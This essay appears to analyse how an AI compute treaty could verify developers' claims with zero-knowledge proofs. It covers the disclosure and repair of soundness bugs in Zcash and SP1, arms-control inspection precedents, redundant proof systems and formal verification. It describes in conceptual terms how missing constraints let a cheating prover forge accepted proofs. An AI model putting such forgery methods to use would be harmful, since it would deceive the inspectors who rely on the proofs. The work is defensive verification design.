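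States may still refuse, because a copy of the weights could be stolen, even when encrypted, and the encryption would have to hold for as long as the weights must stay secret. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography now in use, which will not make this easier to accept. The sealed room could at least be in the developer's own country, and weights usually become less valuable with age. The new proofs should reveal no more than the old ones, because they are also zero-knowledge.

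Privacy law may also require a developer to delete training data, because people in the EU can in some cases have their personal data erased. If a developer deletes 0.1% of its documents, a sample of 1,000 will on average include one that no longer exists. The inspectorate could accept deletions that the developer logged before anyone announced a bug, but it would have to limit their number, because a developer could use any permitted deletion to hide a forgery.

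Even perfect retention exposes only false claims about the committed run, not a second run that the developer never declared.

### What exposed earlier treaty violations

The remaining evidence comes from intelligence agencies and people who know about the cheating. Past arms-control treaties give some idea of what these sources can reveal.

Large structures are difficult to hide. In 1983, American satellites detected a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk whose location violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. Satellites might also reveal an undeclared data centre, but they would not detect a forged score for a model in a declared one.

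Physical samples have sometimes contradicted a written declaration. North Korea had declared a single round of plutonium separation, but when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed material from the country in 1992, the results pointed to several rounds. This resembles generating a new proof from retained data, because the laboratory tested material the state had handed over without knowing how much it would reveal.

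Inspections of declared sites have also missed large programmes elsewhere. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s but learned the extent of its secret enrichment work only after the 1991 war. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest parallel to a forged evaluation, because from outside it looked like permitted research. It continued after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions, but Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989.

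That took 14 years, although the programme employed tens of thousands of people. If on average 10,000 of them knew enough to expose it, there was one such defection in 140,000 person-years. At that rate, a conspiracy of 100 people would have a 0.7% chance of being exposed within ten years. One event is a very weak basis for estimating a rate, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval gives a chance of about 4%. The earlier example assumed that each of 100 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, which gave a 63% chance of exposure. That estimate may be reasonable for a company in a country that protects whistleblowers, but it looks far too optimistic for a secret state programme.

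These cases also leave out any violations that nobody discovered, so they make detection look more reliable than it is. Human sources can be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government relied on a defector known as Curveball, whose account of mobile biological weapons laboratories was false.

Retained data would let an inspectorate test some tips without trusting the source. If an informant describes the bug, engineers can confirm it on their own computers, repair it and ask every party for new proofs. Asking every party also avoids revealing whom the informant accused. If the informant knows only that a compute report is false, new proofs from the same faulty circuit will pass again. The inspectorate would then have to ask to see the data, which the parties had chosen zero-knowledge proofs to avoid.

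## Repairing a bug between parties that distrust each other

When someone finds a bug in ordinary software, they usually tell the maker privately and stay quiet while the maker prepares a fix. Users install the update, and the details come out later, often after 90 days. This works because the maker and nearly all the users want the bug fixed, and the people who would exploit it hear about it last.

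A treaty upsets this arrangement, because the states that have to approve a repair could also exploit the bug. If the inspectorate shows them the faulty code, it gives each of them a way to cheat. It can't hide the repair either, since provers need the new circuit to make proofs and can compare it with the old one. If it stops accepting proofs while engineers work, every state will guess that there is a bug.

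The closest experience comes from Zcash, whose developers repaired serious soundness bugs in 2018 and 2026 in very different ways.

### Eight months of silence

On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, noticed a mistake in the cryptography paper that the currency's proofs relied on. According to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), generating the public parameters had produced extra values, which let a cheating prover turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

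Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, reports that only Gabizon and three colleagues knew of the flaw until 28 October. On that day, 241 days after the discovery, a planned upgrade called Sapling switched Zcash to a different method of producing proofs, which removed the flaw without anyone having to mention it.

On 13 November the company told two other affected cryptocurrencies, Komodo and Horizen, about the flaw and set a 90-day deadline for publishing it. It published the flaw on 5 February 2019. Smaller projects got no warning, and one of them, Bitcoin Private, apparently still had the flaw that day, when its coins were worth about $18 million. Zooko Wilcox told Hackett that the company had not wanted to inform more people until most of the money at risk was safe.

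Keeping the group small made a leak less likely, but it left the bug open for eight months. At the 5.7% yearly rate of rediscovery used earlier, someone else had a 3.8% chance of finding it in that time. Wilcox thought the real risk was low because very few people understood the mathematics.

Parties to a treaty could not use this method. Zcash's users accepted Sapling without knowing everything it was for. A state that approved a change to the verifier code without knowing its full purpose would take a serious risk, because its rival might have used the change to plant a new bug.

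### Four days in 2026

Zcash's developers repaired the Orchard bug in four days. Speed mattered more than in 2018, because Taylor Hornby had found the bug with an AI model that anyone could use.

The correction only replaced a function call that fills in a value with one that also forces the value to equal the right one. Anybody who compared the old and new code would have seen where the bug was, and *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the official account, explains that a direct patch would have revealed too much. The developers therefore began with a rule that rejected every transaction involving Orchard. They activated the corrected circuit only when nobody could use the bug any longer.

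Combining the official account with the times in OSV's advisory gives this sequence:

| Time after the report | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hornby reports the bug to engineers at ZODL, late on 29 May |
| 6.5 hours | ZODL acknowledges the report |
| Within 24 hours | Three engineers find a way to repair it and tell ZODL's chief executive |
| 40–46 hours | ZODL starts to warn miners and exchanges privately that an upgrade is coming |
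| 66 hours | Miners and exchanges receive the software |
| 70 hours | Orchard transactions stop, after a failed first attempt |
| 73 hours | The network is stable again |
| 94 hours | The corrected circuit takes effect and Orchard transactions resume |

The most dangerous period was probably the day before the shutdown, when the bug could still be exploited and a growing number of people knew that something was wrong. Because the repair was rushed, some wallets and public websites were still following the old version afterwards, and users complained on the Zcash forum that they could not move their coins.

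This approach suits a treaty better than the one from 2018, because it doesn't require anyone to approve a change without knowing its purpose. Once the inspectorate has stopped accepting proofs, a state that learns how the bug works can't use it to pass new claims. But Zcash's repair depended on miners and exchanges adopting the new rules voluntarily, and they did so because counterfeiting would have hurt them too. A treaty would lack this advantage, because a state using the bug would prefer to delay the repair.

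### The argument over SP1

People who agree that a bug needs fixing can still disagree about how openly to announce it. In *SP1 Security Update*, Guibas writes that Succinct told all its known customers about the SP1 flaws described earlier, notified users in a Telegram group and posted an advisory on GitHub. The company fixed the flaws in version 4, froze the blockchain contracts that pass proofs to the verifier code, and scheduled its proving service to stop supporting versions 2 and 3 on 15 February 2025.

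LambdaClass, which had helped find the flaws, thought this was not enough. One of its developers said the team went public because Succinct's messages lacked urgency, according to Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*. *succinct vs fede*, a blog post from the blockchain project Nockchain, says that one flaw apparently stayed open for 40 days after its discovery. Anurag Arjun of Avail, a project that uses SP1, told Blockworks that Succinct had repaired the bug responsibly but that the field needed better public disclosure. Succinct's defenders replied that a private report normally comes first, to avoid panic and exploitation.

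The two companies also disagreed about what counted as a bug. LambdaClass had reported that a guest program could stop early and leave its public output unconstrained. Guibas accepted this, but argued that programmers were responsible for writing guest programs that didn't do it. Under a treaty, the definition of a bug could decide whether anyone has to prove old claims again. The parties could avoid the argument by agreeing beforehand to count any flaw that lets a prover pass a false claim as a bug, whether it is in the zkVM, the guest program or the verifier code.

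The parties would also need a right to be told about bugs in software that a company maintains. Under Code4rena's *SP1 Bug Bounty*, researchers need Succinct's clear consent to disclose the bugs they report. This rule is common for commercial products, but it could prevent a researcher from warning an inspectorate that used SP1.

Public announcements create a different problem, because provers can read them on the same day as the inspectorate. In April 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) described another soundness bug in SP1, which affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2. If a treaty had relied on one of those versions, the inspectorate would have had to stop accepting proofs immediately, whatever its own timetable for repairs.

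Shared code makes this more likely. Guibas describes a third flaw, which came from the Plonky3 library and left a value out of the hash. SP1's developers used the library directly and had also copied its logic into another part of their system, so they had to fix both. An inspectorate would therefore need a list of every library in its trusted computing base and someone to watch for announcements about each one.

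### Who maintains the verifier code

The treaty could leave the code to a company, but the laws of the company's home country might require it to report bugs to that country's government first. The parties might therefore prefer an international body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, already handles its instruments this way.

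Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat has custody of inspection equipment. The Secretariat calibrates the equipment, protects it against unauthorised changes and keeps a list of permitted types, which the member states must approve. When inspectors arrive, the host country may check their equipment against the descriptions on the list and turn away anything that doesn't match.

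For proofs, the list would contain the hash of the approved verifier code. A state could check that the inspectorate was running that version. But a repaired version has a new hash, so under the same rule a state could refuse it until the members approved it. The OPCW's members normally meet once a year, which is far too long to wait to repair a soundness bug.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that ended in February 2026, had a faster procedure. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission could change the treaty's protocol and annexes if the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)*, 2010). The commission used this power for technical matters. For example, *Bilateral Consultative Commission Agreement Number 3* (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification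 and Compliance, 2012) covers the purchase of equipment to play back flight data from missile tests. An earlier agreement, published by the US Department of Defense (2012), took effect on the day the two sides signed it.

Adding a missing constraint would probably count as a technical change. Requiring the prover to prove every old claim again might not, because it gives the prover more work and could expose a violation. The treaty should therefore include this requirement from the start.

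A commission of this kind also needs both sides to attend. Russia called off a meeting planned for November 2022 and suspended its participation in New START three months later. If stopping the proofs required a joint decision, a state with a working exploit could keep the faulty version in use by refusing to meet.

A safer rule would let either state stop accepting its rival's proofs without the rival's consent, but require both to agree on the replacement for the faulty proof system. The right to stop should cover only the proofs a state receives. If it also covered the proofs a state has to provide, that state could announce a bug whenever it wanted to avoid proving something.

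States might still claim nonexistent bugs to create a crisis. The treaty could prevent this by requiring anyone who reports a bug to submit a forged proof of a statement everyone knows is false, like LambdaClass's proof that 42 is prime. Anyone can check such a forgery by running the verifier code, and zero knowledge often hides how the forgery was made. The finder could then convince the inspectorate that a bug exists before telling anyone what it is.

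### While the proofs stop

When Zcash suspended Orchard, its users could not spend the coins they held there. A pause in a treaty's proofs would be less disruptive, because developers could keep training. Cankaya's design captures evidence and evaluates it in separate steps, so the network taps would continue to send hashes during the pause. The inspectorate could challenge that part of the record later if the prover had kept the data.

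However, the inspectorate would learn of a violation later than usual. In six weeks, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example can perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, nearly 15 times the EU's threshold. Until the proofs resumed, inspectors could check the chip inventory and the message counts at the taps more often.

Some claims are urgent. If a treaty requires a model to pass a test before release, a six-week pause delays the release by six weeks. The inspectorate could offer to repeat the test on sealed computers at the developer's site. A developer that thought this put its secrets at too much risk could wait instead.

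A pause also warns anyone who has already forged a proof to expect a demand for a new one, and they may try to destroy the data first. If the treaty requires sealed copies, as suggested earlier, inspectors should check the seals when they announce the pause.

The inspectorate must then decide how to treat the claims it has already accepted. Voiding them all would leave even honest states without proof of compliance, while accepting them all would let a forger keep what it gained. Zcash's software keeps separate verification keys for the two circuits, and the developers put "insecure" in the name of the old one. An inspectorate could similarly mark each old claim as provisional and set a deadline for the prover to replace its proof.

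The easiest repairs avoid most of these problems. For one of the SP1 flaws, LambdaClass proposed a quick fix: have the verifier code check a number that was already public in every proof. This would not have changed the verification key, and users could have run the same check on stored proofs to see whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

### A failed check with several explanations

When states re-prove their old claims, some attempts will fail, and the inspectorate has to work out why. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch may come from cheating, from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or from software that mishandled an unusual case, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Plausible excuses weaken deterrence, as the earlier calculation showed, but if the inspectorate treats every malfunction as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites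 the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of what can follow from ambiguous technical evidence.

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to find a middle course. Suppose the inspectorate makes 1,000 checks, and ordinary faults cause 0.1% of an honest state's checks to fail. A cheating state has a failure rate of 0.6%, because it has also falsified some steps:

| Failures allowed per 1,000 checks | Chance of accusing the honest state | Chance of accusing the cheating state |
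|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 26% | 98% |
| 2 | 8% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 72% |

If two failures are allowed per inspection, an honest state faces a 57% chance of at least one false accusation over ten inspections. Allowing four reduces that to about 4%. But a cheater that knows the rule can falsify only enough steps to raise its failure rate to 0.2%, which gives it about a 5% chance of exceeding four failures in any one inspection.

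The inspectorate therefore has to investigate failures, not just count them. Cankaya distinguishes three cases. If the prover can't produce the data, or the data don't match the commitment, it has failed the challenge outright. If the data match but repeating the computation gives a different result, the cause may be a technical fault or a false declaration. If the different parties' checking computers produce conflicting outputs, they release no result. The last two cases lead to an investigation, but Cankaya doesn't specify what that involves, partly because it is a political question.

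The verifier's side can also abuse faults by making its own machine fail on purpose. Each false failure can leak one bit of secret information, so 256 of them could carry a typical encryption key. Cankaya wants both sides to agree on a maximum fault rate, above which the verifier's equipment also comes under suspicion.

New START is a useful model for the investigation. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors could check the tamper-proof seals on the weapons bays of certain stored bombers. If a seal was damaged, they could look inside that bomber's weapons bay and apply a new seal, without having to prove that anyone had tampered with the old one. The annex did not define a damaged seal as a violation, and the host knew in advance how much it would have to show.

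Under the same annex, if the inspectors and their hosts could not settle a procedural complaint on the spot, each side could put its version in the inspection report. The inspectors could also ask the hosts to photograph an object that remained in dispute. For a failed proof, the equivalent would be to save the data, the software version and both sides' explanations before anyone tries to fix the problem.

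A repair adds another possible cause of failed proofs, because the new circuit may contain a mistake that makes it reject true claims. Engineers can check for this by running the new software on training runs whose data are public. If many states' proofs fail at once, the repair is the most likely cause, but if only one state's proofs fail, the inspectorate has more reason to examine that state's data.

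### From report to new proofs: an illustration

The following example is invented, and no treaty contains such a procedure. States A and B each prove their compliance to the other, and a joint technical office runs the verifier code. The bug is the block counter's missing check on the remainder. Each state has 20 accepted compute reports.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A researcher sends the office a forged proof that a public test run of 1,000 units used only three blocks. The verifier code accepts it. |
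| Hour 2 | The office stops accepting proofs and tells both states at the same time. Inspectors check the seals on the stored data. |
| Day 1 | The researcher explains the bug to engineers from both states in a single meeting. The office warns other users of the same code. |
| Day 5 | The engineers finish the repair. The researcher's false values no longer satisfy the constraints, and honest test runs still pass. |
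| Day 14 | Outside reviewers finish their work, and both states approve the hash of the new version. |
| Day 15 | Proofs resume. All 40 old reports become provisional, with 60 days to replace their proofs. |
| Day 75 | The office has new proofs for 39 reports. State B has not been able to prove the last one. |

Both states learn how the bug works at the same time, after the office has stopped accepting proofs. The repair takes much longer than Zcash's 94 hours, mainly because each side has to check for itself that the new code contains no deliberate flaw.

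State B says that a disk failed. It must keep three copies, so the office asks for the other two. If one of them matches the original commitment and yields a valid proof, the disk was the cause and the office closes the matter.

Suppose instead that both copies match the commitment but neither yields a proof. Then the data are intact, and either the report was false or the new circuit has a fault that affects only this run. The circuit has already handled 39 reports and the public test runs, so such a fault is unlikely but possible.

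The treaty now requires state B to open N, the total it committed to before the bug was found, to the inspectors in a sealed room. If N is 350, three blocks was the correct count, and the engineers have to correct their repair. If N is 1,000, state B exceeded the limit. State B can refuse to open N, but the treaty counts a refusal as a violation. An honest state would lose one trade secret, and only after the other copies had failed to settle the matter.

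## Designs that do not rest on one proof system

A cheating prover may exploit a soundness bug before anyone else finds it, however quickly it is then fixed. A treaty can limit the damage by never accepting a claim on the strength of one proof system alone. Nuclear arms control has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because the country showing its warheads and the country inspecting them each have reason to distrust the other's equipment.

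### Whose device measures the warhead

Inspectors can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring radiation that comes from it or passes through it, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains that the usual solution is an information barrier, a layer of electronics or software that hides the raw measurements and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

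Both sides then have to trust the barrier. Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe the two checks this requires in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. In certification, the host, which owns the warheads, checks that the device will not reveal secrets. In authentication, the inspector checks that the device works as designed and that the host has not tampered with it.

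The two checks conflict, because a host that takes a device apart to certify it also has a chance to alter it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how New START dealt with this. Inspectors who brought their own neutron detectors had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the detectors during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and it stored them between inspections. The inspectors mostly checked whether the detectors responded to a known radioactive source. The stakes were fairly low, since the detectors mainly served to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

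A test like that can miss careful tampering, much as ordinary software tests fail to catch a missing constraint. Vavrek and colleagues give an example in which altered software duplicates 10% of a detector's readings, but only during inspection hours. The host could then remove 10% of the radioactive material from a warhead and still pass. Hashing the measurement program would not reveal the alteration, because it is in a library that the program calls.

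To detect tampering, Vavrek and colleagues have the inspector run the untouched device on a secret list of random settings, which can include false clock times, and record the results. After the host returns the device, the inspector runs the same list again and looks for differences. This exposed two kinds of tampering in the laboratory, but the researchers still call authentication an open problem.

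*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a digital barrier built with modern chips is likely to contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray inspection. The barrier therefore moves the verification problem from the warhead to the electronics. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that such electronics may contain spyware or a backdoor.

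Cankaya argues that rival states should stop trying to build a chip they both trust, because there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Cankaya attributes the quotation to a review, but the link leads to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2016 paper by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues that proposes a new inspection method. The method encrypts the measurement physically, without relying on electronics or software. Cankaya's argument is strong for hardware that an opponent may have altered, but it doesn't rule out proving properties of a piece of software.

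Kowitt and colleagues try to make the barrier simple enough to check. Their version has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. The sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. The device counts neutrons in two agreed time windows and shows the totals on a row of lights. In tests, it could distinguish highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. They acknowledge that someone could still substitute a part in the factory or during shipping, and that their work does not cover the detector, the power supply or the cables.

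Inspectors can also ask for several identical devices, choose some at random for the inspection and take the rest to their own laboratory to examine. Suppose the host supplies ten devices and the inspectors use one. If the host has altered one device, there is a one in ten chance that the inspectors use it, and otherwise it goes to their laboratory. If the host has altered all ten, the laboratory receives nine altered devices.

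Letting the inspectorate pick a copy of the verifier protects against tampering with individual devices but not against a mistake in the design. Any soundness bug in a treaty's verifier code will be in every copy.

### A measurement that never records the secret

Glaser and colleagues wanted a measurement that would not record the secret. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same secret, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob opens and checks nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob checks that the totals match. If she has rigged one pair, her trick works only if Bob leaves that pair unopened, a one in ten chance.

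The warhead version uses bubbles instead of marbles. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used detectors that have no electronics and are filled with a liquid in which neutrons create visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with a "negative" of the real warhead's image. Suppose 1,000 bubbles would form at some point with no object in the way, and a real warhead lets through enough neutrons for 300. The host preloads 700, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,000 there and at every other point. The inspector sees a blank image with some random noise. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 450 bubbles would bring the total to 1,150.

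The host could try to prepare a false negative with 550 bubbles to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors go with which object, including a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real. If there are n objects and one fake with one false negative, they end up together with probability 1/n. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test misses with probability β. The chance that the host gets away with it is

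1/n + (1 − 1/n) · β.

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 0.19. Five independent rounds would reduce it to 0.19^5, or about 1 in 4,000. With two objects, the first round gives 50% confidence and five rounds give 95%, according to Glaser (2015).

Philippe and colleagues tried this with steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. An identical arrangement gave a flat result, as it should. They clearly detected three altered arrangements, but replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one gave a borderline result that would need more measurements.

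Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the protocol in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it would be useful with other kinds of detector too. However, they pointed out that the protocol shows only that the objects match each other, so without a trusted reference, the objects could all be empty containers. One suggestion is to take the reference from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a country presumably keeps real warheads on those, but the inspectors would then have to keep track of the reference between inspections.

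Marleau and colleagues also noted that each measurement could take hours, so more than a few dozen per object would be impractical. A failed test also reveals part of the secret. If the neutron source never switched on, for example, the inspector would see the host's entire preload.

The protocol greatly reduces the need for trusted electronics because its security depends on physics and the inspector's random choices. AI verification can copy only the random choices, as the training design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does with its secret seed. A training run is not a physical object that neutrons can pass through, so somebody has to process the numbers on a computer.

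### Three computers that must agree

Cankaya's main plan is designed for parties that will never trust the same computer. It puts at least three small clusters in an air-gapped room at the prover's data centre. The room connects to outside networks only through a few controlled links. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster. The clusters have different suppliers, hardware and software, and the whole room might need only three server racks.

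An inspection would work as follows:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random from the record that the network taps have captured.
2. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, and optical splitters send the same data to every cluster.
3. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it followed the rules.
4. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they all agree, the result leaves the room, and both sides receive a copy. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

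The splitters are among the few parts that both sides have to trust. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, and anyone can examine the joint under a microscope.

The clusters also have to be fast, which normally means using complex chips that nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya therefore gives each party a small, simple computer that sends the work, but not the prover's claimed answer, to fast, untrusted chips. The simple computer then compares their results with the claimed answer itself, so a tampered chip can't just return the expected answer.

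The answers match exactly only if the prover records the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya argues that different hardware can then reproduce the original rounding.

A cheating prover has to fool only two of the three clusters, the verifier's and the third party's. The prover owns the other one and could make it approve anything. That cluster is there to protect the prover's secrets, because it can block a message that contains more than the agreed result. If the prover has an independent 5% chance of an exploit for each of the two clusters it has to fool, its chance of having both is 0.05^2, or 1 in 400. If the third party is secretly on the prover's side, the prover has to fool only the verifier's cluster, and the chance is back to 5%.

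The plan also requires the prover to put its weights and customer data into machines that a rival built. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter, so the room would need much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's plan B because they would make this room unnecessary. The prover and verifier would each use their own computers to create and check the proof, so neither would have to certify or authenticate the other's device. But this approach is slow. One early system needed about an hour on 128 processor cores, and a terabyte of memory, for a model with only 81 million weights.

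Each design asks the parties to trust something different:

| Design | What the inspector relies on | What the prover risks revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic information barrier | a device that the host has not altered | the full measurement, if the device leaks |
| Warhead protocol | a genuine reference warhead and random choices | part of the image, if a test fails |
| Three-party re-execution | its own cluster, the taps and the guarded room | weights and data, if a rival's cluster leaks |
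| Zero-knowledge proof | a sound proof system and a correct checking program | only the claim itself, if zero knowledge holds |

Cryptographic proofs let each side use hardware it trusts, but both sides still depend on the same proof system. One mistake in its design can let the prover deceive every verifier that uses it.

### The arithmetic of shared flaws

An obvious response is to require proofs from several systems. Suppose a developer has to prove the same claim in three zkVMs written by separate teams, and all three proofs must pass. If it has an independent 5% chance of holding an exploit for each system, its chance of holding all three is

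0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

That is a huge improvement on 1 in 20, but it depends on the word "independent". Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a shared flaw, one mistake that defeats all three systems at once. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 = 0.0201, or about 2%.

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding a fourth or fifth proof system would hardly change it. Reducing the chance of a shared flaw from 2% to 1% would halve the total risk.

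John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on roughly 125 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

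Using several versions still helped a lot. Based on the published counts, three versions chosen at random would all fail on the same input about once in a million inputs, compared with once in 1,400 for a single version. If the versions failed independently, all three would fail together less than once in a billion inputs.

The experiment used students and a fairly small program, so its numbers don't carry over directly to zkVMs. Its results are also too reassuring because it used random inputs, while a cheating prover chooses its own input and needs only one that every system wrongly accepts, however rare such inputs are.

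Separate teams have made similar mistakes in proof systems. Six of them, for example, left a value out of the hash. The prover would have to write a different exploit for each system, but once it finds the mistake in one, it will look for it in the others. If the chance of a first exploit is 5%, and success raises the chance of a second to 30% and of a third to 50%, the chance of exploiting all three is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.75%. That is 60 times the 1 in 8,000 chance if the three exploits were independent, at 5% each. Teams that use the same AI model to write their code will probably share even more mistakes.

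Other flaws affect all the systems directly. Three zkVMs might use the same library, the same compiler or the same hash function for commitments. They would also run the same guest program, and three correct zkVMs would all have accepted the forgery of Google's quantum circuit proof. Treaty partners would therefore also need separate guest programs, each written from the treaty's text by a different team. If the text is unclear about what counts as compute, all the teams may still misread it in the same way.

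The exploits have to support the same lie, which gives some protection. A prover with an exploit for division in one system and one for table lookups in another may not be able to claim the same false total in both.

### The price in false alarms

Requiring every system to accept also gives an honest prover more ways to fail. Suppose ordinary faults cause each system to reject 0.1% of honest proofs, independently of the others. Over 1,000 checks, one system has a 63% chance of rejecting at least one honest proof. If three systems must all accept, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.999^3000, or 95%.

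The parties could instead accept a claim if two of the three systems accept it:

| Rule | Prover can forge, independent exploits only | With a 2% chance of a shared flaw | At least one false rejection in 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 5% | 6.9% | 63% |
| Two of three must accept | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| All three must accept | 0.01% | 2.0% | 95% |

If the exploits were independent, forgery would be about 58 times more likely under the two-of-three rule than under the strict rule. When a shared flaw is also possible, the chance of forgery is only slightly higher, at 2.7% compared with 2.0% under the strict rule, and false alarms almost disappear. Two of three may well be the better rule for three proof systems.

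Majority voting would be a poor rule for Cankaya's three clusters, because the prover's cluster and a third party friendly to the prover could outvote the verifier. Voting also can't remove faults in the original record. If a training chip flipped a bit, all three systems would correctly report that the calculation doesn't match.

For a $100 million training run, making the planned set of proofs in three proof systems instead of one would raise their cost from $326,000 to about $1 million, if the other two were equally fast. That is affordable, but engineers would also have to write the floating-point circuits separately for each system, and few people have the skills.

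### Checks of a different kind

Two checks are less likely to share a flaw if they work in different ways. A missing constraint in a zkVM lets a prover get a false proof accepted, but it does not affect a cluster that checks the result by repeating the calculation. Likewise, a hidden backdoor in that cluster's chips would not make a false proof pass.

This suggests keeping some re-execution even after proofs become practical. Cankaya presents proofs as a replacement for re-execution, but also notes that outputs forged in the sealed room would have to pass any later check by proofs. The two methods could run side by side, with proofs covering most of the sample and the sealed room re-executing a few steps chosen after the record is fixed.

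Re-executing even a few training steps could deter cheating. In the earlier example, a penalty of nine times the gain deterred cheating if the chance of detection was above 10%. Suppose a developer has falsified 1% of its training steps and can forge any proof. Re-executing 11 random steps would catch it with probability 1 − 0.99^11, or 10.5%, and re-executing 100 would catch it 63% of the time. If every step is false, as when the model is wider than declared, re-executing one step is enough to catch it.

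For a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, divided into 100,000 steps, each step takes about 3.8 × 10^20 operations. If every party's cluster had 200 chips running at the speeds assumed earlier, one step would take about 80 minutes and 11 steps about 15 hours. Imitating one type of chip on another would take longer. The developer would also have to let its weights into the room, which many developers want to avoid by using proofs, though only for a few steps and not for the whole inspection.

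The two methods can still share a flaw. If the guest program and the re-execution software both count zero compute for layer types they don't recognize, a prover can use such layers to hide compute from both.

The same caution applies to the wider plan by Baker and colleagues. Besides the three layers that rely on people, they propose network taps, analogue sensors that measure things like power use, and security features inside AI chips. They say a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But the taps and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record. If these two layers shared a cluster or analysis software, one exploit could defeat both.

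Many of these technologies don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. It argues that inspectors should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of equipment that nobody can tamper with. That standard suits seals and sensors but is less helpful for proofs, because a prover can exploit a soundness bug without tampering with anything.

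### What a machine-checked proof covers

Another way to reduce the danger is formal verification. Before a computer can check a proof, engineers have to write down exactly what the program or circuit should guarantee. For the block counter, the theorem might be:

For all values N, q and r, if the circuit accepts them, then N is at most 599.

The theorem is so useful because it holds "for all values". Unlike ordinary tests, it covers every false witness, including ones nobody has thought of. If the programmer had left out the check on the remainder, nobody could prove the theorem, because N = 1,000, q = 3 and r = 700 would be a counterexample. For Zcash's Orchard circuit, the theorem would have been that each note has only one acceptable nullifier. An attempt to prove it should have failed at the missing constraint that let Taylor Hornby create counterfeit coins.

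Machine-checked proofs also suit rival states, because each can check a proof on its own computers with software it trusts. It doesn't matter whether a friend, an enemy or an AI model wrote the proof. Unlike an audit, the check can be rerun by computer whenever somebody edits the code.

People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it is the right one. A theorem about "the values that the honest software fills in" would also be true of the faulty block counter, so it would give no protection. If the treaty is meant to limit all training but N covers only the initial phase, even a perfect proof will leave reinforcement learning out of the count. Two proof systems verified against the same wrong specification share a flaw, however different their code is.

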